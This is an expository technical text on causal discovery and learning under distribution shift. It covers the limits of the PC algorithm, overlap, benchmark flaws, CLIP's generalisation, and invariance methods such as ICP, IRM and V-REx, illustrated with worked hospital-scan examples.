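The PC algorithm would need too many tests to be practical on raw data. Even a small digit image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs, and the algorithm may have to test each pair conditional on many different sets of other pixels.

Stronger assumptions can determine the direction of arrows that independences leave undetermined. Reisach and colleagues list several, including linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, and linear effects with Gaussian noise of equal variance for every variable. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms is enough to break the equal-variance assumption.

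### A guarantee without a sample size

The PC algorithm has a consistency proof, but the proof guarantees less than it seems to. It assumes that the graph leaves out no common cause and that the data are *faithful*, meaning that they contain no independences except those the graph implies.

Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, distinguish two kinds of consistency. A method is *pointwise* consistent if, for each possible truth P, the probability of error goes to zero as the sample size n grows. It is *uniformly* consistent if the largest error probability over all possible truths goes to zero:

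pointwise: for every P, limₙ P(error) = 0

uniform: limₙ sup_P P(error) = 0

Robins and colleagues (2003) proved that when the time order of the variables is unknown, the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone do not allow any informative method to be uniformly consistent for causal effects. Without uniform consistency, researchers cannot name a sample size that is large enough whatever the truth is.

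The reason is that two causal paths can nearly cancel. Suppose a drug X₁ raises blood pressure X₂, high blood pressure damages the kidneys X₃, and the drug also protects the kidneys directly:

X₂ = 0.8 X₁ + noise

X₃ = 0.5 X₂ − 0.39 X₁ + noise

Let X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. The covariance of the drug and kidney damage is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.39 = 0.01, a correlation of about 0.009. With 1,000 patients, a standard test at the 5% level finds no dependence in about 94% of samples. The PC algorithm then deletes the link between X₁ and X₃ and, because it separated them without conditioning on X₂, makes X₂ a collider (X₁ → X₂ ← X₃). In this graph, kidney damage causes high blood pressure and lowering blood pressure would not reduce kidney damage, although each unit of blood pressure actually adds half a unit of damage.

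With about 98,000 patients, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the dependence. If the direct effect were −0.399 instead of −0.39, the same chance would require almost ten million patients. However large the sample, the test will probably miss the dependence if the direct effect is close enough to −0.4.

Near-cancellation can occur even if the strengths of the arrows are random. The usual defence of faithfulness covers only exact cancellation, which then has probability zero. Zhang and Spirtes therefore propose *strong faithfulness*, which requires every correlation, including those given other variables, to exceed a fixed number λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to zero. Under this assumption, the PC algorithm is uniformly consistent for linear models with Gaussian noise.

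Uhler and colleagues calculate how often strong faithfulness fails when the strength of each arrow is drawn at random between −1 and 1. They use a slightly weaker version of the condition, which is essentially what the PC algorithm needs. The share of models that violate it is at least 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ, where k depends on the shape of the graph. Their formulas give the following minimum shares for ten variables.

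| Graph with ten variables | k | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | 9 | 61% | 9% |
| Single ring (ignoring arrowheads) | 28 | 95% | 25% |
| One variable acting on another through eight others | 1,032 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 records, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 78,000. So with a typical sample, even for these small graphs, most random models contain a dependence that the algorithm is likely to miss.

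Real effects may not be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the result concerns methods that test partial correlations. Uhler and colleagues mention a likelihood-based method that needs a different condition, but it is unclear how the two conditions compare. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) cites work that confirmed their findings for nonlinear models and neural networks. Lee, Jin and Aragam still cite both Robins and Uhler in *Beyond identifiability* (2026) to explain why proofs about finite samples are so scarce for methods that must learn the variables as well as the graph.

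An algorithm can also return "no conclusion" when the relevant correlations are too weak, as in a modified version that Zhang and Spirtes describe. This version needs a milder assumption but reaches fewer conclusions.

### Overlap disappears as features accumulate

Even the right graph doesn't remove the need for overlap, which gets harder to satisfy as records include more variables.

Suppose patient records contain independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" for 40% of patients at the source hospital and 60% at the target hospital. On any single feature, the hospitals look similar. With 100 features, a typical target patient has 60 "yes" answers, and that exact record is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely at the target as at the source. Counting the "yes" answers identifies the hospital in about 98% of cases. With 1,000 features, the ratio is about 10³⁵. Every record still has positive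 probability at both hospitals, so overlap technically holds, but no realistic source sample contains anyone like the typical target patient.

Researchers often assume *strict overlap*, which caps such ratios at a fixed number. In the example, the cap can hold as p grows only if the average difference per feature shrinks towards zero. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour et al., 2021) shows more generally that strict overlap puts an upper bound on the average difference between the two groups' feature means, and that this bound tightens as the number of features grows.

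This effect is weaker when features are largely redundant, as pixels are, but the pneumonia networks could still almost always tell the hospitals apart. With text, two hospitals will hardly ever produce the same 100-word letter. Dropping features restores overlap, and T alone overlaps perfectly between A and B. But to know that they should keep T, the developers need the variables and the graph they were missing.

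### Simulations that gave away the answer

Most tests of discovery algorithms use simulated data because the true graph is known. Reisach and colleagues found that many of these simulations made the task far too easy. In a simulated chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order.

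They define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths on which the variable at the end has a larger variance than the one at the start. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and the average was above 0.94 in simulations with commonly used settings. They then built a deliberately naive method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM, whose reported results had been remarkably good. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse.

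Rescaling still leaves a clue to the causal order, because correlations tend to grow in the causal direction. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃. Real data may contain no such pattern. In a well-known dataset on signalling proteins in cells, varsortability was 0.57.

### Discovery on real data

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 18 causal discovery methods. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of returned arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. On the benchmark's 1,200 simulated systems, the best method using purely observational data was FoundCause, a network pretrained on many causal systems. Its F1 was between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the type of system. On 13 real datasets, FoundCause's F1 fell to 0.21, while the best method, CDFM, reached 0.39.

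Seven of the real datasets include interventions. One is the protein dataset, with 11 variables and 17 arrows. Four record the operation of an online shop under different traffic conditions. The other two come from Causal Chambers, laboratory devices whose variables a computer can set directly. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes these devices as having a known causal structure. With the intervention data included, another pretrained network, TabCausal, had the best F1, 0.46. Adding these data improved several methods, hardly changed two and made one worse.

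A graph with an F1 of 0.46 is a poor basis for a transport formula, because a single wrong arrow can reverse the advice drawn from it. The low score may partly reflect errors in the reference graphs, which Li and colleagues say nobody has independently verified.

Older methods did not clearly beat guessing on F1 score. *TabCausal* (2026) reports observational results on 13 real datasets from the same sources. A control that puts the variables in random order and regresses each on its predecessors had a mean F1 of 0.24, against 0.18 for the PC algorithm and 0.13 for LiNGAM, which relies on linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Results varied so much between datasets that these differences in F1 mean little. The control did much worse on the number of arrows that must be added, deleted or reversed to correct the graph (60, against 29 for PC and 24 for LiNGAM), because it returns many false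 arrows.

In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) examined why such failures occur. They followed 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters and recorded 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from financial statements. Three annotators, who did not see these data, judged which actions directly affect which items. The researchers then tested how well causal discovery methods ranked those pairs above the others. Within each action, the best method had an AUC of 0.70, while simple correlation between an action and later values of an item reached 0.82.

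But a score based only on how often annotators had called an item directly affected by other actions, with no company data, reached 0.86. When the researchers ranked pairs within each item, which removes this advantage, correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method 0.58, a gap within the margin of error. The scores for correlation and the discovery methods are upper bounds, because the researchers used the annotators' answers to choose their settings.

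One cause of the failure was that 132 of the 222 direct pairs involved actions too rare for a reliable test to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, which better algorithms can't fix. The researchers also gave their tests the annotators' own lists of direct causes, so the tests didn't have to discover the graph. For items such as income and cash flow, this should have removed the indirect associations and left the direct ones. Instead, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.53, close to chance, and at least 64% of the associations detected between pairs with no direct link remained. The graph may lack some causes, there may be hidden common causes, or the tests may be too crude.

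All these datasets are tables with named columns. Learning a graph from scans would mean solving the same problem after first finding the columns.

### Where experts can name the variables

Causal graphs are still useful in the many fields that start with variables people have already named. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider it reasonable in economics, social science and biomedicine to assume that researchers observe most of the relevant causes directly. An epidemiologist who studies smoking and lung cancer has data columns for both, and for age, sex and occupation.

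The researcher also doesn't need discovery for most of the arrows. People usually start smoking decades before they develop cancer, so the direction of that arrow is clear. Uhler and colleagues point out that a known order removes the near-cancellation problem in their three-variable example. She only has to estimate the strength of each possible arrow, holding the earlier variables fixed. In the drug example, she would regress kidney damage on drug and blood pressure together and find a direct effect of about −0.39, which is easy to detect with 1,000 patients. With so few variables, she can also check overlap.

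An epidemiologist still relies on judgement to decide which arrows to leave out, and experts disagree. In the company study, all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 pairs finally labelled as direct. Epidemiologists can at least argue about a specific arrow, and sometimes run a trial to settle it.

A hospital could use a causal graph with scans by asking radiologists to record the texture, T, for each one. This works if the radiologists know which features matter and have time to read every scan. To train a network to read T instead, the hospital needs scans already labeled with T. In hospital A, T agrees with the marker, M, in 74% of patients, so the network can predict T correctly for 74% of them by looking only at M.

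## What representation learning delivers without a guarantee

A hospital without labels for T can still train a network on its scans. The features the network extracts then depend on the training objective and the data, since nobody specifies them.

### What each training objective keeps

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), puts the common objectives into one form. An encoder f takes a view v(x) of a record x, such as a whole scan or a scan with one part covered, and turns it into the representation z = f(v(x)). A second network g uses z to predict some quantity q(x). Training adjusts f and g to minimize the average loss L(g(z), q(x)).

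In *label prediction*, q(x) is the diagnosis, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that g gives to the correct one. The representation must keep everything that changes this probability and may drop the rest. In hospital A a single number is enough, the logarithm of the odds of disease:

log-odds = ±1.39 ± 2.20,

where the first sign is plus if T = 1 and the second is plus if M = 1. The four possible values are 3.58, 0.81, −0.81 and −3.58. T equals 1 for the first and third of them, so no cut-off on this number separates the two textures. The network has kept T, but only mixed with M.

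*Reconstruction* uses the scan itself as q(x) and the squared error over all pixels as the loss. If z is much shorter than the scan, it has to keep whatever changes many pixels strongly, such as the patient's position or the brightness. Omitting a faint texture in one corner of a lung adds little to the loss, even if the diagnosis depends on it.

*Masked prediction* hides part of the record and predicts it from the rest, so z keeps the information in the visible part that helps predict the hidden part. Language models that predict the next word work the same way. If doctors' letters in hospital A name the scanner, that name helps predict the word "pneumonia", and training rewards a model for using the link.

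*Contrastive learning* makes two altered copies of each scan, for example by cropping it in two ways, and trains the network to pick out the matching copy from among copies of other scans:

L = −log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(h, h⁻)/τ)) ].

Here h and h⁺ are the outputs of g for the two copies, h⁻ runs over the outputs for the other scans, s measures similarity and τ is a constant. The representation has to keep what the two copies share and other scans lack, but it can drop anything the alterations change. If the crops usually cut off the marker, M is of little use, but if the alterations include heavy blurring, T may be lost as well. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore decides in advance what the representation should ignore.

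The choice of objective has a large effect even when the rest of the method stays the same. Li, Sun and colleagues tested methods for recovering latent variables with different objectives but the same causal constraint. On simulated images of a ball on a slope, which depend on seven known variables, they measured how well single entries of the representation matched single variables. The average correlation was 0.62 with contrastive learning, 0.48 with reconstruction and 0.38 with masked prediction. R², which usually allows variables to be mixed across entries, was at least 0.88 with every objective. This suggests that the representations contained most of the information about the variables but did not separate them.

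### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ordinary learning theory does provide a guarantee for the source. Suppose the developers choose among N rules using n independent records. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

There are 16 yes-or-no rules on T and M. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.7 percentage points. If "follow M" is wrong for 10% of the recorded patients, its true error in hospital A is therefore at most 11.7%. More records shrink the margin. But "true error" means error on new draws from the same distribution, so the proof does not apply to hospital B.

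Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, extended such bounds to a different target. For every rule h in a class,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

The distance d is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source records and how often they disagree on target records. Developers can estimate d without diagnoses by testing how well a classifier tells source records from target records. As before, λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that one rule in the class can reach. The rule that reaches it is h*.

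The proof compares h with h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target records on which the two rules disagree. That share exceeds the corresponding share in the source by at most ½d. And in the source, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound. (The version mentioned earlier, which gave 1.36 for hospitals A and B, counted the whole distance instead of half.)

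The bound suggests training for a representation in which the source error is low and the two hospitals look alike. *Domain-adversarial training* does this by training the encoder against a second network, which is trained to identify the hospital. But λ also depends on the representation, and computing λ requires target labels. The next table shows the results of applying the best source rule for each representation to hospital B.

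| Representation | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound | Actual error in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M alone | 10% | 0% | 100% | 110% | 90% |
| T alone | 20% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| T and M | 10% | 48% | 40% | 98% | 90% |

M = 1 for half of the patients in each hospital, so the marker's own distribution is the same in both. Minimising the two measurable terms therefore selects M, which is the worst available choice. The bound still holds, but no one could tell that λ had risen to 100% without diagnoses from B.

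### Equal accuracy at home, different behaviour elsewhere

In Hospital A's records, the marker M predicts the disease better than T does, but in other training data the two features may predict equally well. Suppose M agreed with the disease in 80% of Hospital A's cases, as T does. Whenever T and M disagreed, the odds of disease would be even, so "follow T" and "follow M" would both reach the best possible accuracy of 80%. If the marker's relationship to the disease then reversed in a new hospital, "follow T" would still be right for 80% of patients, but "follow M" would be right for only 20%. Which rule the developers got could depend on the random numbers used to start the training.

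In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They retrained networks for photographs, medical images, text and health records, often changing only the random seed. Networks with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data differed much more in accuracy on corrupted photographs and on eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

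More data from the source doesn't fix this, because the predictors agree on the source. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for the specific behaviour the application needs, such as equal accuracy across cameras. Such tests can rule out a bad network, but only if somebody has already thought of the relevant change.

### Accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that the two accuracies, suitably rescaled, often lie close to a straight line. When they do, it is sensible to choose the model for a new environment by its accuracy on familiar data. The relation was much weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

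The line can also correspond to a large drop in accuracy. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Networks trained on it that reach 68% accuracy on new photographs reach only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled examples, for instance by measuring how often several networks agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current methods fail when the shift changes the mix of subgroups and a misleading feature is strongly correlated with the label. On groups without such a correlation, their predictions ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The methods therefore fail in cases like hospital B, where a warning would be most useful.

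### Had the training set already seen the test?

CLIP, a network that OpenAI published in 2021, does far better on drawings than the ImageNet line predicts. It learns to match web images with their captions. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. A version trained on LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, correctly classifies 63% of ImageNet photographs and 49% of the sketches.

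But web collections contain plenty of sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the test sketches, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did, which came to 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still 30 points above the ImageNet line. Copies and close matches therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage.

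But if the test contained a drawing of a dog, drawings of cats could remain in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) removed the whole style. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from *renditions*, such as drawings and paintings. At least 6.4% of the images left in the 2023 study's training set, around 11 million, were renditions.

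They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all natural, and compared it with CLIP trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. On cleaned test sets, the two models did about equally well on natural images, with accuracies of 39.7% and 37.0%. On renditions, the model trained on natural images had an accuracy of 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on the LAION sample. Replacing 13 million of the natural training images with renditions raised the first model's accuracy on renditions to 40.8%.

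So more than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having seen renditions. The remaining 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Natural images also help indirectly, since models that start with more of them need fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the natural-only model's accuracy on most rendition sets stayed at around 0.4 times that of its counterpart. It is plausible that this would continue with billions of images, but the study could not test it.

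In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the styles and objects in the training data separately. The next table gives their models' accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of objects. The training data for every model included ordinary photographs of these objects.

| Sketches in training | Other images: photos | Other images: photos and four more styles |
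| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Other objects on the answer list | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Objects not on the answer list | 27.1% | 36.9% |
| Tested objects included | not reported | 44.3% |

Adding paintings, clip art and other styles to the training data helped with sketches even though the model had seen none. This transfer to a new style covered less than half the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. Adding sketches of only some objects on the answer list could do slight harm, because the model can learn to give those answers whenever it sees a sketch. Sketches of unrelated objects don't offer that shortcut, and adding them raised accuracy by about 8 points. Even the varied training data did not produce good transfer to the very crude drawings called Quickdraw.

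Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *LAION-C*. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and applied them to photographs of 16 kinds of object. One large CLIP-based network correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs. Its accuracy on the distorted ones ranged from 24.6% with pasted-on stickers to 88.2% with a checkerboard of bright and dark squares.

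These numbers look better when compared with human performance. Nineteen participants classified distorted pictures in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best of the 58 networks tested matched or beat the best person on most distortions, though people did better on the strongest version of one distortion. The networks made different mistakes from people, so they probably used different cues.

LAION-C makes it hard to attribute all robustness to familiar test images, but its distortions only hide or damage the picture. They don't make a feature that used to indicate "dog" indicate "cat". In hospital B, the marker is still visible but means the opposite of what it meant in hospital A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal, the way of interacting or a hidden assumption changes.

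### Learning from the target

A model can also receive information from the target while it is in use. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained each network on a single table and applied it to unrelated ones. During training, they repeatedly chose one column to predict and a random selection of the others as inputs. A network trained only on data about colleges performed nearly as well as a random forest, a strong standard method, on 107 other datasets. Performance depended mainly on how many different prediction tasks the training table supplied, and much less on its number of rows.

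This is evidence against the view that a network must be trained on the kind of task it is later given. But the network receives labelled examples from the new table with every question. Shaheen and colleagues argue that it has learned a general procedure for finding relevant examples and combining them. A network of this kind could use a few dozen diagnoses from hospital B to detect that the marker had reversed, but without them it has the same problem as any other method.

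### Does causal confusion survive scaling?

*Causal confusion* occurs when a model treats a feature that merely accompanies an outcome as its cause. There is a simple argument that this can persist even with a large amount of varied data.

Suppose people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream in sunny weather, but the records don't include the weather. On sunny days, 90% wear shorts and 80% buy ice cream. On cloudy days, both figures are 10%. Given the weather, the two choices are independent. One city has sun on 80% of days and another on 10%. Among people in shorts, 78% buy ice cream in the first city and 45% in the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both cities, without the city's name, learns 72%, which is wrong in both. Collecting more data in the same proportions only makes the 72% more precise. Training on data from a city doesn't correct the prediction there unless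 the model can distinguish that city's records from the rest.

The error grows when somebody acts on the prediction. In the cloudy city, handing out shorts at random would leave ice cream sales at 17%, because shorts do not change the weather. A model that has only learned to predict could recommend handing out shorts to sell ice cream. The argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that learn from fixed records and are then allowed to make decisions.

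One weakness is that a large model is usually given more than one feature, and the rest of a text may reveal the city or the weather. Web text also contains explanations of cause and effect and reports of experiments, and a model may learn from these much as people learn most of their science from books.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) developed this objection in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They point out that passive training data isn't necessarily observational, because it can record someone else's interventions. They trained a network to imitate an expert who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the answer to reach a goal. The network never acted during training, but it experimented and used what it found when placed in new systems with causal links that the training data had left out. A language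 model could also apply such strategies when its prompt included a few examples with explanations.

The two positions are compatible because the first concerns what a model can infer from records with an unrecorded common cause, while the second concerns a model that can collect new data. To collect that data, the model must be allowed to experiment, and the experiments must be safe. A hospital, for example, cannot let software assign patients to scanners at random to see how the diagnoses change.

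Later evidence partly supports each side. The constant gap on renditions shows that a larger sample of the same kind does not necessarily make up for a missing environment, and the pathology networks discussed earlier still encode the medical centre. Neither result directly tests decisions under intervention. The networks of Shaheen and colleagues support the reply, because they trained only on fixed records and still learned a procedure for using new examples from an unrelated table. But they received those examples and never had to choose an experiment.

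Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks relying on a misleading feature had often learned the useful one as well, and that refitting only the last layer was enough to switch them to the useful one. This works if the representation stores T and M in separate directions, but it would fail with the single log-odds number above, because no linear last layer can extract T from it.

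The developers also need data in which some patients have the marker without the disease, or the disease without the marker. Hospital B's labelled records would work, as would a few labelled patients from A who went to the "wrong" machine, if the developers knew which patients to pick. If they have records from several hospitals, they may be able to find the unstable feature by comparing the hospitals, which is the idea behind invariance penalties. Ordinary training pools the records and ignores which hospital each one came from.

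## Learning predictors that hold across environments

Suppose the developers can also train on records from hospital D, where half of all patients are sick, as in A. Texture T agrees with the disease in 80% of patients in both hospitals, but marker M agrees with it in 90% of patients in A and only 80% in D. In a pool of equal numbers of records from A and D, M is right for 85% of patients and T for 80%. A model trained the ordinary way on this pool therefore still relies on M, and is still right for only 10% of patients in hospital B.

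P(Y = 1 | M = 1) differs between the two hospitals, at 0.9 in A and 0.8 in D, while P(Y = 1 | T = 1) is 0.8 in both. Several methods use such comparisons to choose features or train networks. These methods require each record to be labeled with its environment, but don't need a graph.

### Testing sets of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for tables with named columns. They assume that some set S* of features satisfies, in every environment e,

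Yᵉ = g(features in S*, εᵉ),

where the function g and the distribution of the noise εᵉ are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the features in S*. The direct causes of Y form such a set if nobody intervenes on Y itself and Y shares no hidden cause with them. The other features may change in any way, and researchers don't have to know which ones did.

The algorithm has three steps:

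1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test at level α (say 5%) whether the distribution of Y given the subset is the same in all environments. A fast version for linear relations fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that all the kept subsets have in common.

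With probability at least 1 − α, every returned feature belongs to S*. A valid test rejects S* with probability at most α, and if S* is not rejected, the features common to all accepted subsets must belong to S*. Errors on other subsets don't affect this guarantee, so the method doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. Unlike the PC algorithm, it also does not require faithfulness.

The guarantee only rules out false discoveries. With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the condition, so the method normally returns no features. More varied environments can allow it to return more. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all direct causes given unlimited data if, for example, each feature has an environment in which an intervention sets only that feature to a value other than its usual mean. In some graphs, a single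 intervention on the right feature is enough.

The results for hospitals A and D are as follows.

| Set of features | Example | A | D | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | P(Y = 1) | 50% | 50% | kept |
| T | P(Y = 1 given T = 1) | 80% | 80% | kept |
| M | P(Y = 1 given M = 1) | 90% | 80% | rejected |
| T and M | P(Y = 1 given T = 1, M = 0) | 31% | 50% | rejected |

The empty set and the set containing T share no features, so the method returns none. This is correct, because T is an effect of the disease and the hospitals recorded no causes. To make predictions, the developers would use the kept set with the lowest error, which is T. This matches the rule that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved to be worst-case optimal, but the 1 − α guarantee doesn't cover this choice. If the test lacks the data to reject M, the developers would choose M because its error is lower. An 80% chance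 of detecting the difference between 90% and 80% agreement requires about 200 patients per hospital.

The number of subsets is a bigger obstacle. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but the 784 pixels of a small digit image have about 10²³⁶. Limiting the size of S* or discarding weak predictors beforehand shortens the search, but neither helps much with scans, because no fixed set of pixels corresponds to T.

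### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search over subsets with training. In its example, cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's. The difference between the percentages suggests that a classifier should ignore the grass, but shuffling the two collections together hides that difference.

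Their method, IRM, trains a network Φ that computes a representation and a classifier w that uses the representation to predict. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w has the lowest loss of any classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

If Φ returns T, the best classifier gives log-odds of ±1.39 in both hospitals. If Φ returns M, the best classifier gives ±2.20 in A and ±1.39 in D, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation that is the same for every patient also satisfies the constraint, but it predicts badly, so T scores better on the objective.

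Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole problem generally infeasible, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1. Φ now produces the prediction itself, and the classifier just multiplies it by a number w, which they fix at 1. The objective becomes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

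The derivative is zero when no small rescaling of the predictions would reduce the loss in that environment. If a rule follows a single feature and assigns probability p to its answer, and the feature agrees with the disease in a share a of patients, the derivative is c(p − a), where c is the log-odds of p. The penalty therefore measures whether the rule's confidence matches its accuracy in every hospital. For a rule that follows T, p = 0.8 is correct in both hospitals, but a rule that follows M would need p = 0.9 in A and 0.8 in D.

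The choice of rule depends on the weight λ. A rule that follows M with p = 0.85 has a total penalty of only 0.015, and its loss over the two hospitals is 0.155 lower than that of T, so T has the lower penalized loss only if λ is greater than 10.

In another example, Arjovsky and colleagues show why simpler remedies can fail. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise of variance v

Y = X₁ + noise of variance v

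X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The two training environments have v = 10 and v = 20. The regression coefficient of Y on X₁ is 1 in both, while the coefficient on X₂ rises from 0.952 to 0.976. The rule Ŷ = X₁ is the only one whose error stays bounded no matter how X₂ changes. Ordinary training instead puts most of the weight on X₂, and so does minimising the worst training error, which is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the errors. Invariant causal prediction rejects X₁ because the noise in Y differs between environments. Training for a representation with the same distribution in every environment would also discard X₁, because the variance of X₁ changes.

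A popular alternative to IRM, V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

so it penalises differences in loss between the m training environments. This works for A and D, where "follow T" has an error of 20% in both hospitals and "follow M" has errors of 10% and 20%. But it fails in the example with X₁ and X₂. The rule Ŷ = X₂ has a mean squared error of exactly 1 in both environments, while Ŷ = X₁ has errors of 10 and 20. V-REx would prefer X₂ for any β. Equal loss is a good sign of invariance only if Y is equally hard to predict everywhere.

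### Shortcuts that look invariant

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that an IRM predictor stays invariant in new environments if its representation and classifier are linear and the training environments are diverse enough. The diversity condition is easy to violate because a network can combine several unstable features into one that looks stable.

Suppose the scans show two markers that are independent given the disease. M₁ agrees with the disease in 90% of patients in A and 80% in D, while M₂ agrees in 80% in A and 90% in D. Let K be the number of markers that indicate disease. In both hospitals, K = 2 for 72% of sick and 2% of healthy patients, K = 1 for 26% of each group, and K = 0 for 2% of sick and 72% of healthy patients. K is therefore exactly invariant across the training hospitals. A rule that predicts disease when K = 2, predicts no disease when K = 0, and follows T when K = 1 is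 right for 93% of patients in both. It satisfies the full IRM constraint and is much more accurate than "follow T". But in a hospital where both markers have reversed, so that each agrees with the disease in only 10% of patients, the rule is right for 15%.

A third training hospital where each marker agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of patients would expose the problem, because K = 2 would then occur in 81% of sick patients. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and each shortcut feature adds one weight that training can adjust. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with Gaussian features where linear IRM can fail in this way unless there are more training environments than shortcut features. For scans, we can't tell how many environments that would require, because nobody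 knows how many shortcut features a scan contains.

Invariant causal prediction would avoid this mistake because it tests M₁ and M₂ as separate columns. It would detect that 69% of patients with M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 0 are sick in A, but only 31% in D. IRM is vulnerable because it can construct its own features, which also lets it work with images.

IRMv1 is weaker still because its penalty imposes only one equation per environment, no matter how many parameters the model has. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can fail even on very simple problems and do worse in new environments than ordinary training.

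Nonlinear networks have a further problem that more data from the same hospitals cannot fix. Suppose a new hospital's scans are much brighter than any in A or D. One network follows T on all scans, while another follows T at familiar brightness levels and M on brighter scans. The two networks give identical answers on every training scan, so they have the same loss and the same penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor of this kind that nearly satisfies the IRM objective in training but behaves like ordinary training on almost all data from a sufficiently different environment. This is again the problem of missing overlap, because an invariance penalty can only compare predictions where the developers have data.

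### Protection against shifts of limited size

Dropping M protects against changes of any size, but it wastes information if hospitals differ only moderately. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2021) is a compromise for linear models that protects against shifts in the averages of variables up to a size the developers choose. DRIG (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) extends this to shifts in variance.

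DRIG treats one environment as the reference, numbered 0. In every other environment, a random shift is added to the variables. For a linear rule with coefficients b, the objective is

L(b) = R⁰(b) + γ Σₑ ωᵉ (Rᵉ(b) − R⁰(b)),

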